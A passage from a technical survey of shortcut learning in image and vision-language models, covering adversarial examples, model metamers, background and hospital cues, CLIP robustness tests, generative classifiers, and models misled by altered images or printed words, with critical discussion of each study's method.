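Nobody can yet control the amount of superposition in a realistic image network, so the evidence there is indirect. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The autoencoders were more accurate on adversarially trained ResNet-18s than on normally trained ones, which suggests that adversarially trained networks have less superposition. In the last group of layers, ordinary images activated an average of 126 features, while strongly attacked images activated 351.

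These results also fit Ilyas and colleagues' explanation. If adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, it has fewer features to store, and its activity becomes easier to describe. The network could then be more robust because it lost those features, not because the remaining ones overlap less.

If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a network could have features for ears and whiskers and still be easy to attack because of how it stores them. If non-robust features are the main cause, the network also relies on patterns that people do not use. Superposition could still explain the mislabelled-image experiment, since Gorton and Lewis suggest that the small changes contain faint mixtures of features that are useful in ordinary images.

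### Effects on unaltered images

Most users never face an attacker, so it matters more to them whether non-robust features help or harm on ordinary data. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the mislabelled-image experiment, with random target labels, on five collections of small medical images. Networks trained on the mislabelled images did much better than chance on unaltered ones. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, was 59.2% for tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.6% for pneumonia in chest X-rays, compared with 50%.

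They then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely less on non-robust features. The image corruptions included blur, noise and altered contrast.

| Images | Training | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
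| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Non-robust features therefore seem to improve accuracy when the images resemble the training data and reduce it when image quality changes. The pneumonia images were an exception, because adversarial training did not give the best results on the corrupted versions. The experiment cannot show whether the features are real signs of disease too fine for a doctor to notice or traces of how a laboratory prepared the images. Both would predict the label in these collections, and blur could destroy both. Testing on images from another hospital would help distinguish them.

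Non-robust features might also mislead a network on an unaltered photograph. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Both networks classified 33,071 photographs correctly, and only the ordinary one was right on another 5,002. Only the adversarially trained network was right on 2,140 (4.3% of the total), which the researchers call "jammed".

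Removing high frequencies let the ordinary network classify 31.8% of the jammed photographs correctly, so fine detail contributed to these mistakes. But the detail was rarely enough to cause them by itself. When the researchers transferred it to photographs that both networks had classified correctly, the ordinary network gave the jammed photograph's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases.

The jammed group is less distinctive than its name suggests. The ordinary network misclassified every photograph in it, so changing the network's answers could raise its accuracy there but not lower it. The same filter lowered accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on the photographs that both networks had classified correctly. It corrected the answers for about 680 photographs in the jammed group and caused errors on about 4,900 in the other.

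The group was also unstable. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 photographs from it and added 873 others, and different architectures had few jammed photographs in common. Many of these may be borderline photographs on which any two networks could disagree. Comparing two ordinary networks trained from different random seeds would show how many disagreements to expect without any difference in robustness.

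### How much of image space a class fills

Attacks start from a real photograph and look for a nearby input that the network misclassifies. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead studied all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For class *c*, this region is

{*x* : *p*(*c* | *x*) > 0.9},

where *x* can be any grid of colour values, including pure noise. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

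To draw samples from the region, the researchers started with random noise and changed it step by step to raise the probability of the class until it passed 0.9. They then measured how widely the samples spread. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along their main perpendicular directions, the participation ratio is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

With three directions of equal variance, the ratio is 3. With variances of 8, 1 and 1, it is 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

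For an ordinary network with 94.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the class regions had a participation ratio of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of each class. For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the ratio was more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

CLIP gave a similar result. The researchers used phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom" and accepted any image whose similarity to the phrase was at least 0.6. The participation ratio was above 135,000 out of 150,528, and it was no different for a meaningless string of letters. The samples looked like noise in both cases.

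Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, then every image, including every photograph of a dog, is close to some point inside it. In a simplified model, the region is a *d*-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of *D* dimensions. The average squared distance to it from a random image is then about

(*D* − *d*)/6,

plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. With *D* = 3,072, this part is about 510 when *d* is 10 but only 2 when *d* is 3,060.

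Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness, those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, and the search had to change the starting noise more to reach their class regions. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71%, people could recognise the samples for horse, dog and deer, and these classes had ratios of only 80 to 140.

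### Unequal comparisons

The figure of 3,060 comes from synthetic images that a network accepts, while the figure of 10 comes from photographs that people have taken. But people also accept many images that nobody has photographed, such as a cat in false colours or behind heavy static. Adding random noise with the same total variance as the photographs would raise the participation ratio from 10 to about 40, and the noisy images would still belong to the human category as long as people could recognise the animals. Drawings and cartoons would widen that category further. A fair comparison would require samples of everything that a person would call a cat, which nobody has.

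The sampling method also raises the network's participation ratio. The starting noise varies equally in all directions, so its ratio is close to 3,072. An ordinary network needs only a small change to the noise before it classifies it as "cat" with high confidence, so the samples keep almost all of the original noise. The ratio of 3,060 is largely a consequence of this, and it adds little to the important finding that so small a change is enough. The result for the meaningless phrase probably has the same cause.

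This also weakens the evidence from the 18 networks. Small changes affect robust networks less, so the search has to replace more of the noise, which can lower the participation ratio by itself. Robust networks also usually give correctly classified photographs only 60% to 70% confidence, so the 90% threshold excludes most ordinary photographs from the regions of robust networks but not from those of standard networks.

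The threshold for CLIP has the same problem. Photographs have a similarity of about 0.3 to a simple phrase that matches them, and random noise has about 0.25. Requiring 0.6 excludes ordinary photographs of bedrooms, so the samples show what can push CLIP's score unusually high, not which images it would normally classify as bedrooms.

The experiment still shows that networks assign images to a category with high confidence in a vast number of cases where people would not. It doesn't establish how many times larger the network's category is than the human one, or that lowering the participation ratio would make a network robust.

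### Metamers in vision and hearing

The second requirement for concept use is that a model's answer must change when the named property changes. Model metamers test this, but adversarial examples don't because they leave the property unchanged, so an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. A model metamer is a synthetic input that produces nearly the same internal activity in a model as a natural input. The name comes from research on human vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that look identical.

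Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them for both image and speech networks. They recorded a network's activity *a* at one layer for a natural image or sound. They then started with random noise and adjusted it until its activity *a*′ at that layer matched, by reducing

‖*a*′ − *a*‖ / ‖*a*‖.

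Each later layer depends only on the layers before it, so two inputs that match closely at one layer also match at all later ones, including in the final answer. The researchers kept a metamer only if it matched the original input much more closely than random pairs of natural inputs match each other, and the network gave the metamer and the original the same label.

People then tried to recognise the metamers. For images, they chose from 16 categories, and for speech, they identified the word in the middle of a two-second clip from a list of 793. They recognised most metamers made from early layers, which closely resembled the originals. They recognised fewer of those made from deeper layers, and for the last layers of standard image networks their accuracy was close to chance. Metamers made from the late layers of speech networks sounded like noise. The networks classified the metamers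 as accurately as the natural inputs.

This pattern appeared in all ten image networks in the main experiments and in both speech networks. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Training on stylised images did not make the metamers easier to recognise, so texture bias cannot explain the problem.

Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in both vision and hearing, while training with random changes of the same size did not. But among adversarially trained image networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. This makes sense if robustness tests and metamer tests measure different faults, since a network can stop reacting to changes that people ignore and still miss changes that people notice.

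Other networks usually failed to recognise late-layer metamers too. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, not required by the task. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, built on this by generating metamers that matched the activity of several networks at once. With a group of CNNs, even late-layer metamers became recognisable, although the researchers judged this with other networks and image-quality measures, not human participants. A group of standard transformers did not produce the same improvement.

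People might have such peculiarities too. If researchers could measure someone's brain activity and build images from noise that reproduced it, other people might not recognise those images. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can currently run this test. But they argue that large peculiarities are not inevitable in a system that recognises objects, because changes to training and architecture made the networks' metamers much more recognisable.

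The search also starts from noise and stops as soon as the activity matches, which favours metamers that look like noise. When the researchers added a preference for smooth images, people recognised more of the metamers, but still fewer than they did for an adversarially trained network. Passing the test would also mean little, because a model that copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers but could not classify anything.

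### How people respond to adversarial images

People are somewhat sensitive to the patterns that mislead networks. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes experiments in which Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. People did well above chance on most of the images when they could choose from a set of labels. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that small changes designed to fool several networks at once could also bias people's own answers when they saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second.

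These results suggest that some adversarial changes contain a trace of the target class that people can detect. But guessing a computer's answer from a short list is much easier than recognizing the object without help, and a slight bias in people's hurried answers is a much smaller effect than the near-total failure of an ordinary network under attack.

A network's category therefore has a different boundary from the human one, excluding some images that people accept and including many that they reject. The network may still use shape or meaning for the photographs inside the boundary, as the linear classifier does when the fine details are left alone. CLIP, for example, gives specially constructed noise a higher similarity score with "a photo of a bedroom" than real photographs of bedrooms receive, yet it handled the shuffled photographs of Burgert and colleagues about as well as people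 did.

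## Tests on new places, backgrounds and styles

Few users would ever encounter adversarial or synthetic inputs, but ordinary inputs, such as a photo of a cow on a beach or an X-ray from another hospital, can also expose shortcuts. If a model recognises cows partly by the grass around them, its accuracy should fall on cows photographed without grass.

However, accuracy can also fall because the new photographs are blurrier or show smaller animals or rarer breeds, so a drop alone does not identify which cue the classifier relies on.

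### Separating a missing cue from a harder picture

Suppose an engineer tests a bird classifier on 1,000 photographs of waterbirds, 950 with water behind the bird and 50 with land. The classifier gets 95% of the first group right and 70% of the second. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 70% = 93.75%,

which hides the problem. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group with the lowest score, which is 70% here.

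An engineer can detect the weakness from worst-group accuracy but needs a matched control to find its cause. For example, the engineer could cut the birds out of both groups of photographs and place them on plain grey. The table shows two possible results.

| Cause of the gap | Over water | Over land | Cut out of water photographs | Cut out of land photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier relies on the background | 95% | 70% | 85% | 85% |
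| The birds in the land photographs are harder to recognise | 95% | 70% | 92% | 67% |

In the first case, the gap disappears when grey replaces the backgrounds. In the second, it stays at 25 points. The grey may lower accuracy because it is unfamiliar, but it should affect both groups similarly, so the engineer compares the gaps rather than the scores.

The Waterbirds dataset shows waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto both water and land backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds over water but only 70.1% over land. CLIP recognised 99.1% of landbirds over land and 90.5% over water, so the background must have influenced its answers in some way other than land simply making birds harder to see.

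In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP had to classify images as spiders or crabs, and it labeled only 42% of the spiders on beaches correctly. Random guessing would score 50%, so the beach backgrounds probably caused some of the errors, although a general bias toward "crab" could have the same effect.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) used training images of clothes placed on photographic backgrounds. Three versions of the data each had a different planted cue: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that went with the label, or a tint over the whole image. A fourth version, the control, was built the same way but had no planted cue, so it shows how well a model does when the clothes are the only guide.

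### The classic tests

The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona also tested classifiers on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. The classifiers made roughly twice as many errors at new sites as at familiar ones. Cropping the photographs to the animal reduced the errors, but the classifiers still did worse at new sites, which suggests that lighting, angle or distance also mattered.

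In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Kai Xiao and colleagues swapped the backgrounds of images from nine broad ImageNet categories. They pasted each object onto a background from a random category and, as a control, onto another background from its own category. Both versions contain traces of the pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the influence of the background. Recent models handle the random backgrounds fairly well. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.9% accuracy on them for a large CLIP model and 81.1% for a smaller one.

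Other tests change several things at once. For ObjectNet (2019), people photographed household objects in unusual positions, from unusual angles and in different rooms. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scores 77.2% on ImageNet itself, 36.6% on ObjectNet, 39.8% on ImageNet-R and 27.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, according to *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023). These losses are large, but they do not show which cue the model relied on. A sketch, for example, lacks colour and texture as well as a photographic background.

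### Models trained on the web

CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images from the web, did far better on these tests. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) compared it with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy, about 76%. CLIP scored about 72% on ObjectNet, 89% on renditions and 60% on sketches.

The web is full of sketches and paintings, so these styles were probably not new to CLIP, and its success on them might not mean that it learned what objects look like in any style. To test how much similar training images helped, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the web images most similar to the test images, until the rest were no more similar to them than ImageNet's photographs are, and then retrained CLIP. Its accuracy fell by 11.1% on sketches and 6.0% on renditions, in relative terms. Near-copies of the test images therefore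 explain only a small part of CLIP's success.

Removing near-copies still leaves many other sketches in the training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), much of the same group filtered the data by style instead and trained CLIP models only on natural photographs. They concluded that a significant part of CLIP's performance on renditions comes from training on renditions.

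*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test meant to be new even to models trained on data from the web. Older tests add blur and noise, which are common online, whereas LAION-C uses six artificial distortions, each at five strengths. Nineteen people saw distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds each and chose from 16 categories. The table gives the highest model accuracy on each distortion, alongside the human scores.

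| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles replaced by other photographs of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Shifted strips and colours | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Picture redrawn in short vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Checkerboard of bright and dark squares | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Covered with geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
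| Covered with pieces of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

Overall, the best model scored 67.5%, the best person 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. The best web-trained models can therefore handle images unlike those they were trained on.

They may do so without recognising the object. The pieces of other photographs covered 66% of the object on average at the weakest setting and 92% at the strongest, and Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that models used the background still visible between the pieces. The models also made different mistakes from people. Their agreement with people was at most about 0.45, on a scale where 1 means errors on exactly the same images and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

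### CLIP and animal backgrounds

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for background cues that CLIP could have learned from the web. They collected wildlife photographs, labelled the backgrounds by hand and tested a CLIP model on each combination of animal and background. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, pairs each of 45 kinds of animal with one background on which the model did well and one on which it did badly. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

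| Model | Training data | Easier background | Harder background | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to select the photographs | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's web images | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger model | OpenAI's web images | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, filtered web images | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
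| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 83.7% | 72.7% | 11.1 |

Larger CLIP models and those trained on carefully filtered data lost less accuracy, but more data alone did not consistently help. *From What to How* (2025) also found that larger CLIP models are less affected by spurious cues. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. This is true of many pairs of similar models, but the CLIP model trained on DataComp lost less accuracy than the ImageNet ViT-L/16.

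The selection method also inflates the drop. Choosing a model's best and worst backgrounds guarantees a gap for that model, and the gap includes the effect of anything else that makes the photographs hard to classify, such as an unusual pose. ImageNet models lost accuracy too, although nobody chose the photographs to lower their accuracy.

As a matched control, Rubinstein and colleagues cut out the animals and placed them on grey. For a large CLIP model, the gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. More than half of it remained without the original backgrounds, which suggests that many photographs in the harder group are harder for reasons other than their backgrounds. The method used the correct label to choose which cut-out to classify, but the gap was almost the same without the label, at 8.8 points.

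Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, found an even smaller role for the background in CLIP's errors. They clustered similar parts of each image, blocked CLIP's attention to one cluster at a time and measured how much its score for a label fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the most important parts lay mainly in the background, which was true of 6.2% of errors in the easier group and 7.3% in the harder one. Most errors confused similar animals, such as a jaguar with a cheetah.

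This method can miss some effects of the background. When a classifier mistakes a jaguar for a cheetah, the spots may account for most of the "cheetah" score while dry grass puts "cheetah" ahead of "jaguar", and the error would still count as caused by the animal.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore also changed only the backgrounds, using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 categories in 20 settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, hardly at all for some categories and by more than 50 for others. In the paper's 2026 supplement, people rated the edited images 4.86 out of 5 for how well they preserved the objects. But a new background, such as a kitchen, may contain other objects that CLIP could name instead. Regenerating each object's usual background with the same editing model would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the editing itself.

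CLIP clearly uses backgrounds, but the gap in CounterAnimal overstates how much they contribute to its errors on those photographs.

### Generative classifiers

The high shape-bias scores of image generators suggest another way to avoid shortcuts. An ordinary classifier learns *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier learns *p*(*x* | *y*), the probability of an image given a label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

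*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*x* | *y*) *p*(*y*).

An ordinary classifier can stop learning once it can identify most waterbirds by the water around them. A generative classifier must also model the bird, because the bird is part of the image. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) confirmed part of this reasoning in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, using a collection of online comments. The error signal from examples that fitted the shortcut soon vanished for the ordinary classifier, as in gradient starvation, but not for the generative one.

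They then trained diffusion models and ordinary ResNets from scratch on several image datasets. In the table, the harder test for Waterbirds and CelebA is the worst group. In CelebA, few of the blond people are men. For Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides, the harder test uses slides from a hospital absent from training.

| Dataset | Ordinary: usual test | Ordinary: harder test | Generative: usual test | Generative: harder test |
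|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA, blond hair or not | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17, tumour or not | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |

The clearest evidence of less reliance on a shortcut comes from CelebA, where the generative classifier did better on the worst group despite doing slightly worse overall. On Waterbirds, it did better on both tests, but its results followed the same trend as those of the ordinary classifiers, so its advantage there may come from better recognition in general.

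A simpler experiment shows when the method fails. Li, Kumar and Pathak compared linear versions of the generative and ordinary classifiers on data containing noise, a real cue and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. When the real cue varied little within each class, the generative classifier almost ignored the shortcut after 16 training examples. When they made the real cue four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both the usual and the harder test. The generative classifier relies most on whichever cue is most consistent within a class, which may not be the cue that defines the label.

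*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports the opposite result for backgrounds. A diffusion classifier lost 15 to 19 points when the researchers altered the background's colour or texture, far more than OpenCLIP did. Removing the background lowered its score from 91.4% to 81.3%, while OpenCLIP's stayed about the same, at 97.1%. A diffusion classifier compares the whole restored image with the original, so background pixels count as well as the object's. A model that learns to generate entire images can therefore learn about the object and still be influenced by its surroundings.

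### Hospitals as a hidden cue

The pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). John Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana.

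Networks could identify whether an X-ray came from NIH or Mount Sinai more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients using only the hospital system, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from them, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

This drop could have had other causes, such as different patients or equipment. Zech and colleagues therefore selected training X-rays so that pneumonia was equally common at Mount Sinai and the NIH. The network then did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on new ones from the first two systems. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one of the two as at the other, the score on new X-rays from those systems rose, but the score in Indiana did not. Only the link between hospital and disease had changed, so this is strong evidence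 of a shortcut.

Early COVID-19 detectors had a more extreme version of the problem. Researchers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so a detector could infer the label from the source alone. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee rebuilt such detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). The AUC was about 0.99 on new X-rays from the same collections but about 0.70 to 0.76 on X-rays from other sources. The networks had relied partly on printed markers near the edges of the images and the position of patients' shoulders.

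Tissue slides also differ between hospitals, because laboratories stain and scan them differently. This may be why the ordinary classifier scored 17 points lower at the new hospital in Camelyon17.

Pretraining on large numbers of slides has not removed this problem. Edwin de Jong, Eric Marcus and Jonas Teuwen audited ten pathology foundation models, which researchers adapt to many diagnostic tasks, in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). They found the images that each model represents most similarly and calculated

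*R* = (similar images of the same tissue or cancer type from other centres) / (similar images of other types from the same centre).

A value above 1 means that biology affects similarity more than the medical centre does. Only one model exceeded 1, and only slightly. The models' internal activity also revealed the centre more accurately than it revealed the type of cancer.

When classifiers built on these models made mistakes, they tended to confuse a cancer with other types from the same centre. Information about the hospital therefore affected some diagnoses, which its presence in the models would not prove on its own.

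### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a successful outside test applies only to the model tested, because models that score almost the same on ordinary photographs can learn different rules, a problem D'Amour and colleagues described as underspecification. Their 50 copies of a ResNet-50 had nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

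How much the copies vary depends on the kind of change. On ObjectNet, the standard deviation was only about 0.2 points, so the copies were about equally weak. D'Amour and colleagues also trained several copies of a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. The copies performed similarly on photographs from the types of camera used in training but varied more on a type that was not. A hospital should therefore test the exact copy it plans to use, and test it again after retraining, even if accuracy on the original test set has not changed.

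### What a pass establishes

A model can pass a test on new images because its shortcut still works on them. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio compared a ResNet-50 with CCT, a transformer that also uses convolutions. Both scored about 80% on ImageNet. CCT had the most frequency shortcuts of the four networks they tested, yet it scored 57.7% on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs, while the ResNet-50 scored 48.9%. Those images preserve much of the texture that most of the shortcuts depend on.

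If a pneumonia model stays accurate at an outside hospital, it probably does not depend much on cues that differ between the hospitals, such as a metal token. It may still depend on cues the hospitals share. For example, many hospitals use portable machines to X-ray patients too ill to stand. A model could use the look of those images to predict pneumonia at these hospitals, then fail at a clinic that uses a portable machine for everyone.

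Passing several such tests is better evidence that a model uses the concept if each test breaks a different link between a cue and the label. A hospital that only wants to know how accurate the model is on its own patients may not need that evidence, but it would have to test the model again when its equipment or patients change.

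## Vision-language models shown unusual images

A vision-language model can answer some questions about a photograph without using the relevant part of the image. When asked how many legs a dog has, it can recognise the dog, recall that dogs have four legs and answer "four". This answer is right for almost every photograph of a dog, so an ordinary test cannot show whether the model counted the legs.

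This failure differs from texture bias because a model that miscounts legs has usually identified the animal correctly. The competing cue is often the model's knowledge of what is usually true, or text in the image, much as audio-language models can rely on a speaker's words instead of the tone. Like the shape-texture pictures, these tests put cues in conflict.

### One altered detail

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, altered images of familiar things and asked mostly counting questions. The models answered every question about 66 unaltered images correctly. On the altered images in the main test, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the answer the researchers had predicted for a model relying on prior knowledge or the surrounding pattern.

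| Subject | Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Logos | Different number of stripes, circles or points | 6.1% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | Answer reversed in half the images | 50.9% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% |

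The illusions raise the average score because they came with yes-or-no questions, on which guessing scores 50%. Without the illusions, the average would be 11.4%. Recalled facts are not the only cause of the errors, because models also made mistakes on grids with patterns the researchers had invented. When models miscounted the contents of the odd cell, 56% of their answers matched the surrounding pattern.

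Vo and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Grok-4, the newest models at the time, which did similarly badly. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used an automated pipeline to build a test with images such as a furry ceramic mug, and kept only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had answered wrongly. Six models scored between 17.8% and 31.3%. Like a search for adversarial examples, this selection keeps only failures, so the scores don't show how often models fail on unusual images in general.

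*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) provides a better estimate because it pairs each altered image with an unaltered one. Its 554 pairs include a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models chose from four possible counts. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Each human answer was the majority choice of 25 people, so individuals probably scored somewhat lower.

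The usual count made up 77% of the models' errors on altered images, compared with about a third if the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options. Models gave the usual count more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of answers) than when one was added (22% to 36%).

Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the subject from the image. Three changes helped a little:

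- Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points.
- Warning the models that some images were altered also raised it by 4.3 points.
- Letting four of the models reason before answering raised it by 3.8 points.

The main results come from models with reasoning turned off, so they may understate what the same models can do.

Weak counting also contributes. Accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. A model that cannot count the parts reliably may rely on prior knowledge instead.

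Training can reduce the problem, but the improvement may not carry over to other objects. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two small Qwen2.5-VL models initially scored 0% on the altered animals from the 2025 benchmark. Training on simple drawings of birds and four-legged animals raised their scores to between 22% and 35%, but the gains on other objects were smaller and less consistent.

### Printed words

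Text attached to an object can change how a model classifies it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Vo and colleagues found a smaller effect when they added the subject's name to their altered images, such as "Adidas" on a picture of a four-striped logo, which lowered counting accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points.

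*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Stroop test from psychology, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. People are slower and less accurate when the word conflicts with the ink, as when "RED" is printed in blue. The researchers printed ten colour words in ten colours, which gave 90 images with a conflict.

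In images of colour words printed in a different colour of ink, CLIP chose the right phrase for the printed word 97.8% of the time, but the right phrase for the ink colour only about 20% of the time. With the letters scrambled into a meaningless word, it identified the ink colour about 78% of the time. CLIP could therefore detect the colour, but a readable colour word interfered. The interference may occur because web captions often repeat the words in a picture.

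Six models that generate text gave mixed results. When asked "What color is the word in this image?", Kosmos-2 never reported the ink color, while LLaVA reported only the ink color in 54.4% of cases where the word and ink conflicted. The question is ambiguous, since "red" could reasonably describe the word "RED".

Prompt wording strongly affected Qwen2-VL's accuracy, as it did shape bias. The model scored 60.0% with a short question about the ink colour, but 31.1% with a longer prompt that told it to ignore the written word. Other prompts produced scores from 24% to 97%. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems.

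### When the image overrides knowledge

Models can also make the opposite mistake. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, tested five small models on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. When asked about "this strawberry here", the models usually named the visible colour correctly. When asked what colour a strawberry usually is, they often gave the colour in the picture, so accuracy fell from over 90% with ordinary pictures to between 17.7% and 55.7% with recoloured ones.

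The researchers then traced how a model resolves the conflict. They ran it on the same picture once with each question, and copied internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts changed the answer. Information about the visible colour took effect in earlier layers than knowledge of the usual colour.

Knowledge of the usual colour depended on a few attention heads, components that pass information between parts of the input. Switching off these heads, between 2.5% and 4.8% of the total, changed 68% to 96% of answers about the usual colour to the visible one. It changed at most 7.5% of answers about the visible colour. These models therefore seem to answer from the image by default and to need these heads to answer from knowledge instead.

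This analysis covers only pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly. For LLaVA-NeXT, that was at most 22% of the pictures. The results also concern colour, which often covers much of an object and is easy to detect, whereas a fifth leg is a small detail. This difference may explain why models relied on the image in one test and on prior knowledge in the other.

A model may detect the right evidence and still not use it. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, asked models to complete sentences such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". In their example, the women are playing soccer and the men volleyball, but a model answers "volleyball". When they made such errors, the four models in one comparison still confirmed that the correct item was in the image 64% to 93% of the time.

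However, the correct answer to that question was always "yes". For questions whose correct answer was "no", such as "Are the women playing volleyball?", accuracy was 16% to 30%. A tendency to say "yes" could explain part of both results, so they are weak evidence that the models understood the scene.

### A weighted combination of evidence

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small models an image and a passage of text that supported different answers to the same question. They blurred the image and replaced words in the passage to varying degrees. Each model's preference shifted gradually towards whichever source was clearer.

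Their equation for this preference is

*s* = *β*_T *e*_T + *β*_V *e*_V + *π*₀.

Here *s* is the logarithm of the odds that the model prefers the text's answer, so it is positive when the model favours the text over the image. The terms *e*_T and *e*_V measure how far the text and the image each shift the model's preference when shown alone. The weights *β*_T and *β*_V allow for a general bias towards one source, and *π*₀ is the model's preference before it sees either.

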